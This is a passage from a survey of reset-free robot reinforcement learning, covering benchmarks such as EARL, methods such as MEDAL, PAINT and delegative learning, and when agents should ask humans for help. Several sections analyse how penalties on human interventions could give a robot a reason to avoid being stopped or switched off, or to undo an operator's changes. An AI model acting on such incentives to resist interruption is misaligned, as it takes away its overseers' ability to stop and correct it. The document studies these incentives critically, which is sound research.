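In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) question whether the robot should restore the scene. Restoring a scene after an arbitrary failure can be harder than the original task, so a robot that could do it would already have much of the skill it is meant to learn. In their system, FIND, a vision-language model identifies which tasks from a fixed list are possible after each attempt. If the cube is in the bowl, the robot can practise taking it out.

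FIND weights each possible task by its failure rate over the last 20 attempts, with a small minimum so that every task can still be chosen. If three tasks are possible and their success rates are 90%, 50% and 20%, their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, and the robot chooses them with probabilities of about 7%, 36% and 57%. The same vision-language model compares images from before and after the attempt to decide whether it succeeded.

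Over eight real tasks, the average success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and people had to restore the scene 30 times. That is about once every 15 attempts, or every 12 minutes, so somebody had to stay nearby. Gupta and colleagues' robot hand ran for ten times as long without help, but on a narrower set of tasks with a planned route back from each failure.

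One simple way to reset a mobile robot less often is to let it carry on after a collision. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to reach a goal among obstacles. Usually, any collision sends the robot to a new random starting point. They instead let it continue from where it hit the obstacle until it had collided a fixed number of times.

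The learner still treats each collision as termination, with a penalty of 10 points and no later value. Wang and colleagues leave out later value because any collision counts as a failure in their tests. They also delete the first collision-free step after each collision from the training data, so that the learner does not treat recovering from a collision as a normal part of the task. Farrahi and Mahmood's walkers, by contrast, were reset after each fall, but the learner did not treat the fall as termination.

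With a budget of two collisions, the success rate rose from 93% to 96% in the training environment and from 74% to 80% in an unfamiliar one. The average test run in the training environment also fell from 87 steps to 57. The budget probably helped by allowing more practice near difficult obstacles, which the usual resets would have cut short. Training took place entirely in simulation, so these figures do not include the damage extra collisions could do to a real robot.

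### Needing fewer interventions and accepting a stop

For most of these methods, success means that people have to intervene less often. This is a different aim from making an agent indifferent to being stopped. Safe interruptibility requires that interruptions do not distort what the agent learns, however many there are. A robot could meet that standard even if its operator stopped it a thousand times a day, while a robot that has run for 60 hours without help might not meet it. A robot could have a low intervention count because it stays out of trouble or because it prevents its operator from stopping it.

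None of the experiments tested how a robot responds when someone wants to stop it for their own reasons. In Leave No Trace, a person intervenes only when the algorithm signals that a hard reset is needed. The forward policy receives no explicit penalty for a hard reset, so the method does not directly reward it for keeping people away. But the reset policy receives reward for restoring the starting state, whoever changed it. If an operator deliberately moved an object out of the robot's way, the reset policy could learn to move it back.

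Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the learning algorithm include a different penalty for each kind of hard reset. This would teach a robot to be more careful with a wine glass than with a wooden block. But as with the reset penalties for simulated walkers, a penalty that also applied when an operator stopped the robot could give it a reason to resist being switched off. To avoid this, the designer would have to penalize only rescues that the robot's own actions made necessary, and the software would need information about why the person had stepped in.

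## The EARL benchmark and how much learning depends on resets

The reset-free methods in the previous section were tested with different tasks, demonstrations and allowances of resets, so their results are hard to compare. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), some of whom also worked on VaPRL, built a common test called EARL, a set of six simulated robot tasks. Their paper, *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, also defines what it means to learn without episodes. On each task, they compare methods that get very few resets with an ordinary learner that gets one after every attempt.

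### Two scores for the same learner

In the EARL framework, the environment starts once, in one of the usual initial states, and then runs without episodes. At each step, the learning algorithm uses everything that has happened so far to produce an action $a_t$ and a policy $\pi_t$, which is its current best guess at how to do the task. The action need not come from that policy. For example, a robot learning to close a door may open it to set up its next attempt.

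One way to score the algorithm is to test the policy from a fresh start. If $J(\pi)$ is the discounted reward that a policy can expect from the initial states and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, the algorithm's total shortfall is

$$\mathbb{D} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\bigl[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\bigr].$$

Suppose $J$ is the success rate and the best policy always succeeds. An algorithm that fails for 100,000 steps and then always succeeds has a total shortfall of 100,000. An algorithm that reaches 90% immediately and never improves adds 0.1 to its shortfall at every step, so its total is smaller for the first million steps and larger after that.

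The other score is the average reward over the algorithm's whole lifetime. It measures everything the robot does while learning, including exploration, rather than the performance of one fixed policy. Over an infinite lifetime, a slow start would not affect this score, but Sharma, Xu and colleagues averaged over a finite training run, so slow learning lowered it.

The two scores can disagree because practice costs reward. If a robot earns 1 point for every step on which the door is closed, it does best over its lifetime by closing the door once and leaving it alone. A robot that spends half its time reopening the door earns about half as much but gets far more practice. Eysenbach and colleagues' agent that kept the ball in its cup had the same problem. In one of the EARL tasks, a gripper moves a mug to one of four places on a table, and the two scores almost reverse the ranking:

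| Method | Final test score (maximum 1) | Average reward during training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC with rare resets | 0.32 | 0.012 |
| Learned reset policy | 0.94 | 0.005 |
| R3L | 0.96 | 0.001 |
| VaPRL | 0.98 | 0.009 |

In the door task, the door was closed for 37% of ordinary SAC's training steps, yet SAC's final policy scored 0 when the test began with the door open. But practice can also make up for the reward lost while practising. VaPRL had the highest average reward of any method on this task, 0.57, because it got good at closing the door.

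On the benchmark's website, Sharma, Xu and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot. Its owner might care how clean the kitchen stays over the robot's lifetime, or how well the robot does a specific job, such as turning off the stove. The paper recommends the lifetime score for robots that keep learning where they work. The test score suits robots that need many attempts to learn and will have nobody to set up each attempt.

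### What a rare reset means in hours

EARL's framework treats an intervention as a small chance ε, at every step, that someone returns the world to an initial state:

$$\tilde p(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(s' \mid s,a) + \varepsilon\,\rho(s'),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of initial states. The average gap between interventions is $1/\varepsilon$ steps. For a robot that acts ten times per second, the gaps are as follows:

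| Steps between resets | ε | Time between resets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 28 hours |

Ordinary episodic training falls in the top two rows. Sharma, Xu and colleagues would prefer no interventions, but they consider the bottom two rows reasonable because a person could check on a robot every few hours or days.

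An intervention here is one more transition, and the lifetime score counts the reward that follows it. As with the random resets of simulated walkers, the agent cannot influence ε, the probability of an intervention, so interventions mainly affect what it experiences while it learns. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* shows this effect in small grid tasks, where random resets sped up Q-learning more than they sped up a similar agent that moved at random and learned nothing. The resets did not change the policy Q-learning ended with. The learners stored their values in tables, so resets can help even without the instability of neural networks.

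### The cheetah and the fish

Before turning to their own tasks, Sharma, Xu and colleagues tested how much SAC relies on resets. They trained it to control two simulated animals, a cheetah that runs across an endless plain and a fish that swims to a target. They varied the interval between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps, and SAC did much worse on both tasks as resets became rarer.

In theory, less frequent resets should hardly affect the cheetah's learning, because running is the same task anywhere on the plain. Sharma, Xu and colleagues attribute the effect to combining bootstrapping with neural networks. Each step's value estimate depends on the next step's, in a chain of up to 200,000 steps. In ordinary episodic training, many implementations use the reward alone as the target when an episode ends, so the last target in the chain doesn't depend on another estimate.

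They restored that fixed point without resets by using the reward alone as the learner's target on every thousandth step, as if the task had terminated, while the cheetah kept running. This target is wrong, since more reward does follow, but the error is small. On average it works like a 0.1% chance of permanent shutdown per step, which at γ = 0.99 lowers the value of a steady reward of 1 per step from 100 to about 91. The cut-off also depends only on the clock, so it doesn't make one state look safer than another. Pardo and colleagues' correction for time limits keeps the later value, which is more accurate, but here the less accurate target was more stable and largely solved the cheetah's problem.

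Changing the update rule did not help the fish, because it does not create more practice at reaching the target. The cheetah practises running with every stride, but a fish that has reached its target has to leave before it can practise reaching it again.

### Six tasks with and without resets

In all six EARL tasks, the robot must undo its work or move on to a new goal before it can try again.

| Task | What the robot has to do | Demonstrations of the task and its reverse | Steps between resets in EARL training | Steps between resets in ordinary training |
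|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Move a mug to one of four places | 12 and 12 | 200,000 | 200 |
| Door | Close an open door | 5 and 5 | 200,000 | 300 |
| Peg | Pick up a peg and insert it | 10 and 10 | 100,000 | 200 |
| Kitchen | Operate a microwave, a burner and cabinets | None | 100,000 | 400 |
| Light bulb | Pick up a bulb with a four-fingered hand and move it | None | 400,000 | 400 |
| Minitaur | Walk to different places in a pen on four legs | None | 100,000 | 1,000 |

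The mug, door and peg tasks give a reward only when the robot has succeeded, which is why they come with demonstrations. The other three also reward progress. Sharma, Xu and colleagues ran each method five times, with SAC as the underlying algorithm. The version with rare resets and no other help included the cheetah's modified update. These are the final test scores, where 1 is the maximum for the first three tasks:

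| Method | Mug | Door | Peg | Kitchen | Light bulb | Minitaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −2,705 | −239 | −1,041 |
| Learned reset policy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −2,733 | −242 | −986 |
| R3L | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 | −2,639 | 729 | −186 |
| VaPRL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Ordinary SAC, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,204 | 2,029 | −42 |

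VaPRL has no scores for the last three tasks because Sharma, Xu and colleagues ran it only on tasks with demonstrations. According to the paper's text, R3L beat frequent resets on the Minitaur, but in the paper's scores R3L did worse.

How much a robot loses without resets depends on the task. Three reset-free methods did better on the mug task than SAC did with a thousand times as many resets, and a learned reset policy was enough for the door task. No reset-free method did much better than ordinary SAC on the kitchen task. The difference was sharpest on the peg task, where training with frequent resets led to a perfect score and training without them failed almost completely, even though every method had the same demonstrations.

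### Where the robots got stuck

Sharma, Xu and colleagues suspected that resets help by keeping a robot close to the start and the goal. They mapped where robots spent their training time with frequent resets and with a learned reset policy. Without frequent resets, the gripper drifted to the corners of the table, the peg got stuck around the box it was meant to go into, and the Minitaur strayed far from its goals.

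These maps cannot establish cause and effect, because a robot that has learned little will also end up in odd places. Later experiments give more direct evidence. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) introduces MoReFree, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside it. In a fifth of its practice rounds, the robot travels between the test goals and the initial states, and in the rest it heads for unfamiliar places. Yang and colleagues found that the successful return trips often began with the robot or the object in a corner or against a wall.

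They also compared MoReFree with a version that explored without these trips. On the three hardest of their eight tasks, MoReFree collected between 1.3 and 5 times as much data near the start and the goal, and its final performance was 13% to 45% higher. Sending the robot only to starts and goals also worked badly, because it explored too little.

The design of the workspace also matters. In *Demonstration-free Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Implicit and Bidirectional Curriculum*, Kim, Cho and Kim (2023) trained a simulated arm to push a block on a table where an invisible limit kept the block from falling off and could bounce it back towards the middle. Yang and colleagues replaced the limit with solid walls, made the area three times as large and let the gripper open and close. Kim and colleagues' method then failed, even with three times as much training, and the block spent long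 periods in corners. Walls keep objects within reach, as the VaPRL paper recommended, but a corner can be almost as bad as a trap if the robot hasn't yet learned to get objects out of it.

Dropping an object can have the same effect. *MILES* (2024) describes tests of other reinforcement learning methods with no resets during training, on simulated peg and light-bulb tasks that are not part of EARL. The gripper opened at random during exploration, dropped the object, and never picked it up again in the training time allowed.

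### Coping with unfamiliar starts

Wandering makes learning harder, but it also gives a robot more varied practice. Sharma, Xu and colleagues tested the final policies for the mug task from starting positions spread evenly over the table, instead of the usual ones. VaPRL's performance fell by 2% and the learned reset policy's by 14.3%. SAC with frequent resets, which had scored lower to begin with, fell by 37.4%. The test covered a single task, which the reset-free methods had already mastered, so it shows only that these methods can produce more robust policies when they succeed.

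It may also explain how they beat frequent resets on the mug task. Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022), in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents on that task in ordinary episodes. One always began from the usual start, and the other began from states that a good policy passes through on its way to the goal. The second agent learned faster and ended up nearly 18% better, though both were tested from the usual start. Some of its attempts began close to the goal, where it could succeed easily, and it could build on those successes from further away. Standard resets therefore give an agent many attempts, but from fewer starting points than would be useful.

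### Has the gap closed?

Sharma, Ahmad and Finn turned this result into a reset-free method, MEDAL. Its backward policy is trained to return the robot to states like those in the demonstrations, anywhere from the start to the goal. A classifier estimates the probability $C(s)$ that a state came from a demonstration, and the backward policy receives a reward of $-\log(1-C(s))$. The reward is about 2.3 when this probability is 90% and 0.1 when it is 10%.

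MEDAL was the first of these methods to make real progress on the peg task. RISC, a 2024 method from Patil and colleagues, scored about the same. It switches direction when the agent is confident of reaching its goal.

| | Mug | Door | Peg | Minitaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reset-free score in 2021 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 | −186 |
| MEDAL (2022) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 | n/a |
| RISC (2024) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | −322 |
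| Ordinary SAC, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −42 |

MEDAL's peg score has a standard error of 0.16 over five runs, so the difference between 0.40 and 0.42 is too small to be meaningful. Patil and colleagues' final scores do not support their figure caption, which says that RISC matches or beats episodic training on the peg. On the Minitaur, RISC did worse than R3L had in 2021. MEDAL cannot run there because the task has no demonstrations.

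For the mug and the door, the gap had closed by 2021 if the robot had demonstrations. Kim and colleagues later removed the need for demonstrations. Their method sends the robot back towards the start only after a failed attempt, and it chooses gradually harder goals for both the attempts and the returns. On six tasks, including the mug and the door but not the peg, its success rates were comparable to those of training with frequent resets.

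MoReFree also did well on the mug task, without demonstrations or a reward from the environment, but it failed on the door task. The absence of resets was probably not the main reason, because the algorithm it builds on still could not close the door reliably after a million steps of episodic training, while SAC could after 200,000. Yang and colleagues think the door's movement is hard for a learned model to predict.

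The peg results are different when the robot learns from camera images. In *Self-Improving Robots*, Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) extended MEDAL to images in a method called MEDAL++. They report that it outperformed every method they compared it with on the door and the peg, including one with a reset every 200 steps. But MEDAL++ had a reset every 25,000 steps, four times as often as in the original peg task. It also relied more on the demonstrations, replaying them more often and rewarding the policy for imitating them.

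Imitation works well here. A policy that only copied the demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning, inserted the peg 70% of the time in the image version. MEDAL and RISC scored about 40% with exact positions instead of images. The setups differ too much for a precise comparison, but the low peg scores are probably due to poor use of the demonstrations as well as the lack of resets.

So the gap has closed on two of the six tasks. It remains wide on the original version of the peg task, and it closed on the image version only with more frequent resets and more imitation. It also remains open on the Minitaur, and none of these later papers reports a score for the kitchen or the light bulb. Some newer work, such as the FIND system from Fang and colleagues, measures progress on real robots instead, so its results cannot be compared with EARL's.

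MEDAL++ was also tested on a real robot arm, but not compared there with training that used frequent resets. For each task, the robot received 50 demonstrations of the task and 50 of its reverse, then practised for 10 to 30 hours.

| Task | Success after imitation only | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cube, familiar starts | 85% | 100% |
| Grasping a cube, unfamiliar starts | 8% | 82% |
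| Hanging a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Covering a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Inserting a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

The largest gain was for unfamiliar starts, which fits the finding on the mug. People still had to reset the scene repeatedly for the first half hour and then about once an hour on average, though they sometimes left the robot alone for several hours. At the robot's speed of roughly 3.5 steps per second, one reset per hour is one every 12,600 steps, about eight times as often as in EARL's peg task. Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues say that these resets can be important because a robot that explores poorly may stay stuck even in a state it could, in principle, get out of.

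## When a learner should call for help

In EARL, a person resets the world on a fixed schedule, whether or not the robot is stuck. A robot that could tell when it needed help would take up less of that person's time. It could also ask before doing something that nobody can undo, which matters most when no reset is available.

### Why one wrong step can defeat any learner

The opening section described a robot facing two doors that lock behind it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a similar example from Marcus Hutter, with two possible worlds. In world 1, action α leads to a reward of 0 forever and action β to a reward of 1 forever. In world 2, the rewards are swapped. The table gives the regret after $m$ steps, which is the reward lost compared with the best policy.

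| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose α | $m$ | 0 |
| Choose β | 0 | $m$ |

A robot that chooses α with probability $p$ has an expected regret of $pm$ in world 1 and $(1-p)m$ in world 2. Whatever $p$ is, the expected regret is at least $m/2$ in one of the two worlds, so the average loss per step never shrinks in that world.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two common ways to avoid this problem. One is to assume that there are no traps. The other is to divide time into episodes, and either reset the world after each one or measure each episode's regret from the state the agent's earlier mistakes have led to. Measured from that state, a robot behind the wrong door has no further regret, because no policy could earn any reward there. Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility has the same feature, since it starts from the agent's own history.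 Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret measured this way eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

Leike uses a condition called recoverability. Suppose one agent behaves as badly as possible for $t$ steps and then switches to the best policy, while another follows the best policy throughout. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their future values shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. With a constant discount factor, this is a very strong requirement. In dry weather at γ = 0.9, the warehouse robot's future is worth 10 if it is outside and 9 if it is still inside. This gap stays at one point however large $t$ gets, so even this harmless task fails the condition. The condition is easier to meet if the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, because it then has more time to make up for a mistake.

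### Handing over the risky step

Kosoy's solution is to let the agent delegate. At any step it can hand its action to an adviser, who acts in its place while it watches. The adviser must meet two conditions in every state:

- The adviser never takes an action that lowers the best long-run reward still available.
- The adviser takes an optimal action with a probability above some fixed ε, where optimal means best for every discount factor close enough to 1.

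The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It regularly samples a hypothesis according to its current probability and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take that action in the current situation. If so, the action might be fatal, and the agent delegates to the adviser. After every step, it updates the probabilities and deletes hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

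In the two-door example, this takes one delegation. The adviser would never choose α in world 1 or β in world 2, so as far as the agent knows, either action could be fatal. The agent delegates, sees the adviser choose β, and concludes, without any loss, that it is in world 1.

Kosoy proves a regret bound for this method that requires neither episodes nor an environment free of traps. For a large effective horizon $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, regret grows at most in proportion to $H^{3/4}$, and the number of delegations is very likely to be of order $H^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 100 million steps would mean a regret of at most a million points, or 1% of the maximum reward, and about 100 delegations.

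However, the regret bound for any particular world has large constants, including a factor of $N^{3/2}$ for $N$ hypotheses. With ten hypotheses and every other factor set to 1, the bound exceeds the maximum possible reward until the horizon passes a million steps. The method also needs finite numbers of states and actions, and its settings depend on the discount factor.

The adviser doesn't have to be good at the task. An adviser who picks at random among safe actions can qualify, so an agent that always delegated might get little reward. Kosoy's agent learns from the adviser which actions are safe and works out for itself which of them bring the most reward. But the adviser must never make a fatal mistake, even by accident, and few human supervisors could promise that.

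### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A real robot rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so it cannot learn about each state separately. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) lets the agent generalise from similar situations. It scores the agent by its probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, which is the product of its chances at each step. A small average risk can still give a poor score over a long run. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 steps.

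They assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If a learner in situation $x$ takes the mentor's action for situation $x'$ instead of the mentor's action for $x$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$, where $L$ is a constant.

This is not enough by itself. Suppose situations are random points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help to predict it in the next. With $L = 1$, a wrong action carries at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that has asked about very few sections must guess, and it is wrong about half the time. Over a million steps, its chance of survival is about 4 in a million, although the mentor would certainly have survived. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose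 rate of asking falls to zero becomes almost certain to end in catastrophe as the run gets longer.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but before acting it compares its current situation with those in which the mentor chose the same action, and asks for help if none is close enough. The learning algorithm makes mistakes rare, and this check limits the harm each one can do. As the planned run gets longer, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero.

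Plaut and colleagues left open whether such an agent could also earn a high reward in a decision process with traps. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved that it can. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state and let each follow its own path, so an agent that enters the wrong door while the mentor enters the right one loses a point at every later step. To bound this regret, they split it into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor reaches and the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would take in the agent's states. An agent that is good enough at avoiding catastrophe keeps both losses small.

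If $n$ numbers describe each situation, regret and requests for help both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent in a one-dimensional world would ask for help on about 3% of a million steps. With ten dimensions it would ask on 53%, and would need $10^{22}$ steps to bring the rate down to 10%. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large. They suggest that data collected in advance could improve the bounds, because the agent would not have to ask for help across the whole space.

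The method also depends on a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody yet has for complex inputs. It guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can do much better than its adviser. But it allows the mentor to be imperfect. If the mentor sometimes causes a catastrophe, the agent will do so at a similar rate.

### What one run receives

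Regret bounds like these concern expected reward, which is an average over all possible runs. A robot that picks one of the two doors at random has an expected reward of half a point per step, but any single run gives it either 1 point per step or none. If the robot could reset, its average reward over many runs would approach one half, but without resets it has only one run.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward process ergodic if the long-run average within one run equals the average across many runs. Its example is a robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps, but on each trip there is a 1% risk that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct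 route will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

In this case, the expected total gives the right answer if it covers enough trips. The robot on the direct route can expect 90 × 0.99/0.01 = 8,910 points over its whole life. The safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onwards, and it also has the higher average reward, because the direct route's average falls to 0. The figure of 89 points is misleading only because it covers a single trip.

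Baumann and colleagues' other example is harder to fix. An agent starts with 100 points and repeatedly bets on a fair coin, gaining 50% of its stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. If it always stakes everything, its expected wealth grows by 5% per round and reaches about 13,000 after 100 rounds. But a run with 50 heads and 50 tails ends with only 0.5 points, because a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A few extremely lucky runs account for the high expected wealth. Maximising average reward doesn't help, because that criterion is also an expectation over runs and so favours staking everything.

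Staking a quarter of the points each time would turn the same 50 heads and 50 tails into 186 points. A quarter is the fixed stake that maximises the average logarithm of wealth, and so the growth rate of a single long run. Baumann and colleagues describe three methods of training for growth within a single run. All three beat standard training on the coin game, but researchers have tested them only on fairly simple tasks.

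### Learning to recognise a dead end

In Kosoy's and Plaut's methods, the learner asks for help before a dangerous step. In many robot experiments, asking afterwards is enough, because a person can put everything back. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues developed the PAINT algorithm for such cases in *When to Ask for Help* (2022). They call a state irreversible if the robot cannot get back from it to its starting conditions without help, for example because it has pushed an object off the table. The robot does not know in advance which states are irreversible.

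PAINT learns to recognise irreversible states by asking a person whether particular states are reversible. It needs few answers because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. To find where the robot got stuck, the person can judge the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. A stretch of 25,000 steps takes about 15 answers.

These labels change what the robot learns. For an action that leads to an irreversible state, the target value is

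$$\frac{R_{\min} - \epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

which is what the robot would get if it received slightly less than the lowest possible reward forever. With rewards between 0 and 1, a margin $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is −10. An ordinary termination would be worth 0, which could attract a robot whose other rewards were negative.

The labels also train a classifier, a network that estimates the probability that a state is reversible. When the estimate drops below one half, the robot asks for help. It may then take some random actions, which provide more examples of irreversible states. When the person resets the scene, they also label the steps since the last reset.

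| Simulated task | What counts as irreversible | Resets | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug | Mug dropped outside a boundary | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | Peg dropped off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running at a set speed | Robot flipped onto its back | About 750 | 8,748 |

On the mug and peg tasks, this is about one reset every 25,000 steps, up to 15 times fewer resets than earlier methods needed. One of those methods, Leave No Trace, may ask for a reset even when the robot could still recover. MEDAL, which has no rule for asking, received only 10 scheduled resets and made little progress.

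Counting only resets understates how much supervision PAINT needs. If a reset takes 30 seconds and a label takes 5, the mug task needs 40 minutes of resetting and 85 minutes of labelling. Leave No Trace needs no such labels.

The classifier can also make mistakes. In a maze task, it labelled every area away from the route to the goal as irreversible, which happened to help by keeping the robot on the route. The opposite mistake is worse, because a robot that doesn't detect that it is stuck won't ask for help. Xie and colleagues warn that this could happen if the robot first meets irreversible states late in training. They prove a limit on how much classifier errors can reduce the robot's reward, but the limit is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, it allows an error of 0.01 to cause a loss of about 200 points, twice the highest possible value.

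### What an attempt costs

PAINT mainly aims to use few interventions, and it does not count the robot's own time against it. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) count every attempt against the robot. Their robot, a cheap arm called the SO-101, practises two tasks that undo each other. One policy puts a cube in a tray, and the other returns it to the table. In an early session, the arm twice failed to pick the cube out of the tray, hovering just above it. Its scheduler, the program that chooses the next task, would have kept repeating the attempt, each taking 48 seconds.

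Telrandhe and Sharma record three costs for each attempt $n$:

$$c_n = (t_n, d_n, h_n).$$

Here $t_n$ is the time taken, $d_n$ is the total movement of all the joints, as a rough measure of wear, and $h_n$ is the number of human interventions. The scheduler should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_n \bigl(G_n - \lambda_t t_n - \lambda_d d_n - \lambda_h h_n\bigr)\right],$$

where $G_n$ is how much the robot's skill improved and the λs are prices set by the operator. The arm's policies do not yet learn from practice, so for now $G_n$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

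Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, each second carries a penalty of 0.01, and joint movement carries no penalty. A 48-second retry with a 10% chance of success has an expected value of 0.1 − 0.48 = −0.38. If a person repositions the cube, the next attempt might take 25 seconds and succeed 90% of the time, for an expected value of 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65 before subtracting a penalty for the help. Asking is then better than retrying if that penalty is less than 1.03, slightly more than the reward for one success.

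So far, Telrandhe and Sharma have tested only two simple rules, neither of which uses penalties. Under the first, the arm calls for help only when the cube is out of reach. Under the second, it also calls for help after two failures in a row.

| | Ask if the cube is out of reach | Also ask after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions of about ten minutes | 3 | 2 |
| Successful attempts | 79% | 66% |
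| Execution time lost to failures | 27% | 36% |
| Interventions per success | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Human time per success | 2.3 seconds | 10.4 seconds |

Five sessions are too few to show much about which rule is better. If the two rules were equally good, a difference in success rates at least this large would occur about 21% of the time, and a difference in time lost to failures at least as large as the one observed would occur 40% of the time. Five of the six interventions under the second rule came from a single session. Most of the extra human time was spent on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, which can happen under either rule. The additional requests for help accounted for only 0.8 of the 10.4 seconds.

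The records suggest why asking for help after two failures brought no benefit. When the arm had just failed to put the cube in the tray, its next attempt succeeded 8 times out of 13 (62%), close to its overall success rate of 60% on that task. A reset is useful only if the robot would do better from a fresh start, and there was no sign here that it would.

The full scheduler has not run on the arm. Telrandhe and Sharma applied a simplified version to the recorded data. It calls for help if the expected improvement in the success rate, multiplied by the 50 seconds of robot time that a success takes, exceeds $\lambda_h$ times the 8.8 seconds that a reset takes. With $\lambda_h = 1$, the success rate would have to rise by about 17 percentage points. The estimated improvement was negative at all ten decision points, so the rule never called for help. These decisions were sensible, but they don't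 test the choice of $\lambda_h$, since any positive value would have led to the same ones.

The replay also penalizes each second of human time, whereas the original formula penalizes each intervention. Under the original formula, one repair that took 130 seconds would have counted the same as an 8.8-second reset.

### Requested help and unrequested stops

A penalty for each request gives the robot a reason to ask only when the help is worth more than the person's time. Plaut and colleagues keep reward and requests as separate goals because they see no clear way to weigh one against the other. For the robot facing two doors, the largest penalty it should accept depends heavily on the objective. At γ = 0.99, the good door is worth 100 points and a guess is worth 50, so the robot should accept a penalty of up to 50 points for advice. At γ = 0.9, it should accept only 5. Under average reward,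 it should accept any finite penalty. A penalty that works well for misplaced cubes could therefore lead a robot to guess when a mistake would be permanent.

When an operator stops the robot without being asked, however, the operator has already decided that the stop is worth their time. Penalizing the robot for it would not improve that decision and would only give the robot a reason to avoid being stopped, as with the reset penalties for simulated walkers. Telrandhe and Sharma's $h_n$ counts every human intervention, whoever starts it. If an operator often paused the arm during one task to use the table, a scheduler penalized for $h_n$ could learn to choose the other task. The arm has few other ways to avoid a stop, but a more capable agent might have more.

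Penalizing only requests would remove this incentive but give the robot a reason to wait for rescue instead of asking. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 for a request and 0.01 for each second that passes, and a person who notices that the robot is stuck will rescue it without a penalty. If the robot expects someone within 30 seconds, it does better to wait. The person still has to do the work and also has to keep watch, which requests were supposed to avoid. The rule suggested earlier for hard resets penalizes only rescues that the robot's own actions made necessary. It avoids both problems if the penalty is the same whether or not the robot asked. The rule needs the kind of record that Telrandhe and Sharma kept when they separated human time by cause.

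The two kinds of intervention also provide different information. When Kosoy's agent delegates, it can treat the adviser's action as evidence about what is safe. But a robot halted because the building is closing could learn to stand still when it should be working if it mistook the halt for advice about how to do the task. Other stops do signal a mistake, like those in Pronovost and colleagues' lunar lander test.

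## A coding agent retrained on its users

Nobody can reset the world of an agent that edits a company's code, updates its database and writes to its customers, the way an experimenter can put a robot arm's cube back on the table. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled about a million actions by agents built on its models and classed 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each action independently had that chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action.

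Reversible changes can also outlast the session. A user may close the chat a minute after the agent fixes a bug, but the code may run for years. The work has no natural end after which reward stops mattering, so a designer training on it has to choose where each example begins and ends. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a system that trains a code-completion model on whether users accept its suggestions. If the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, the suggestion counts as rejected, even if the user is still reading it.

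### Handing back a cooling plant

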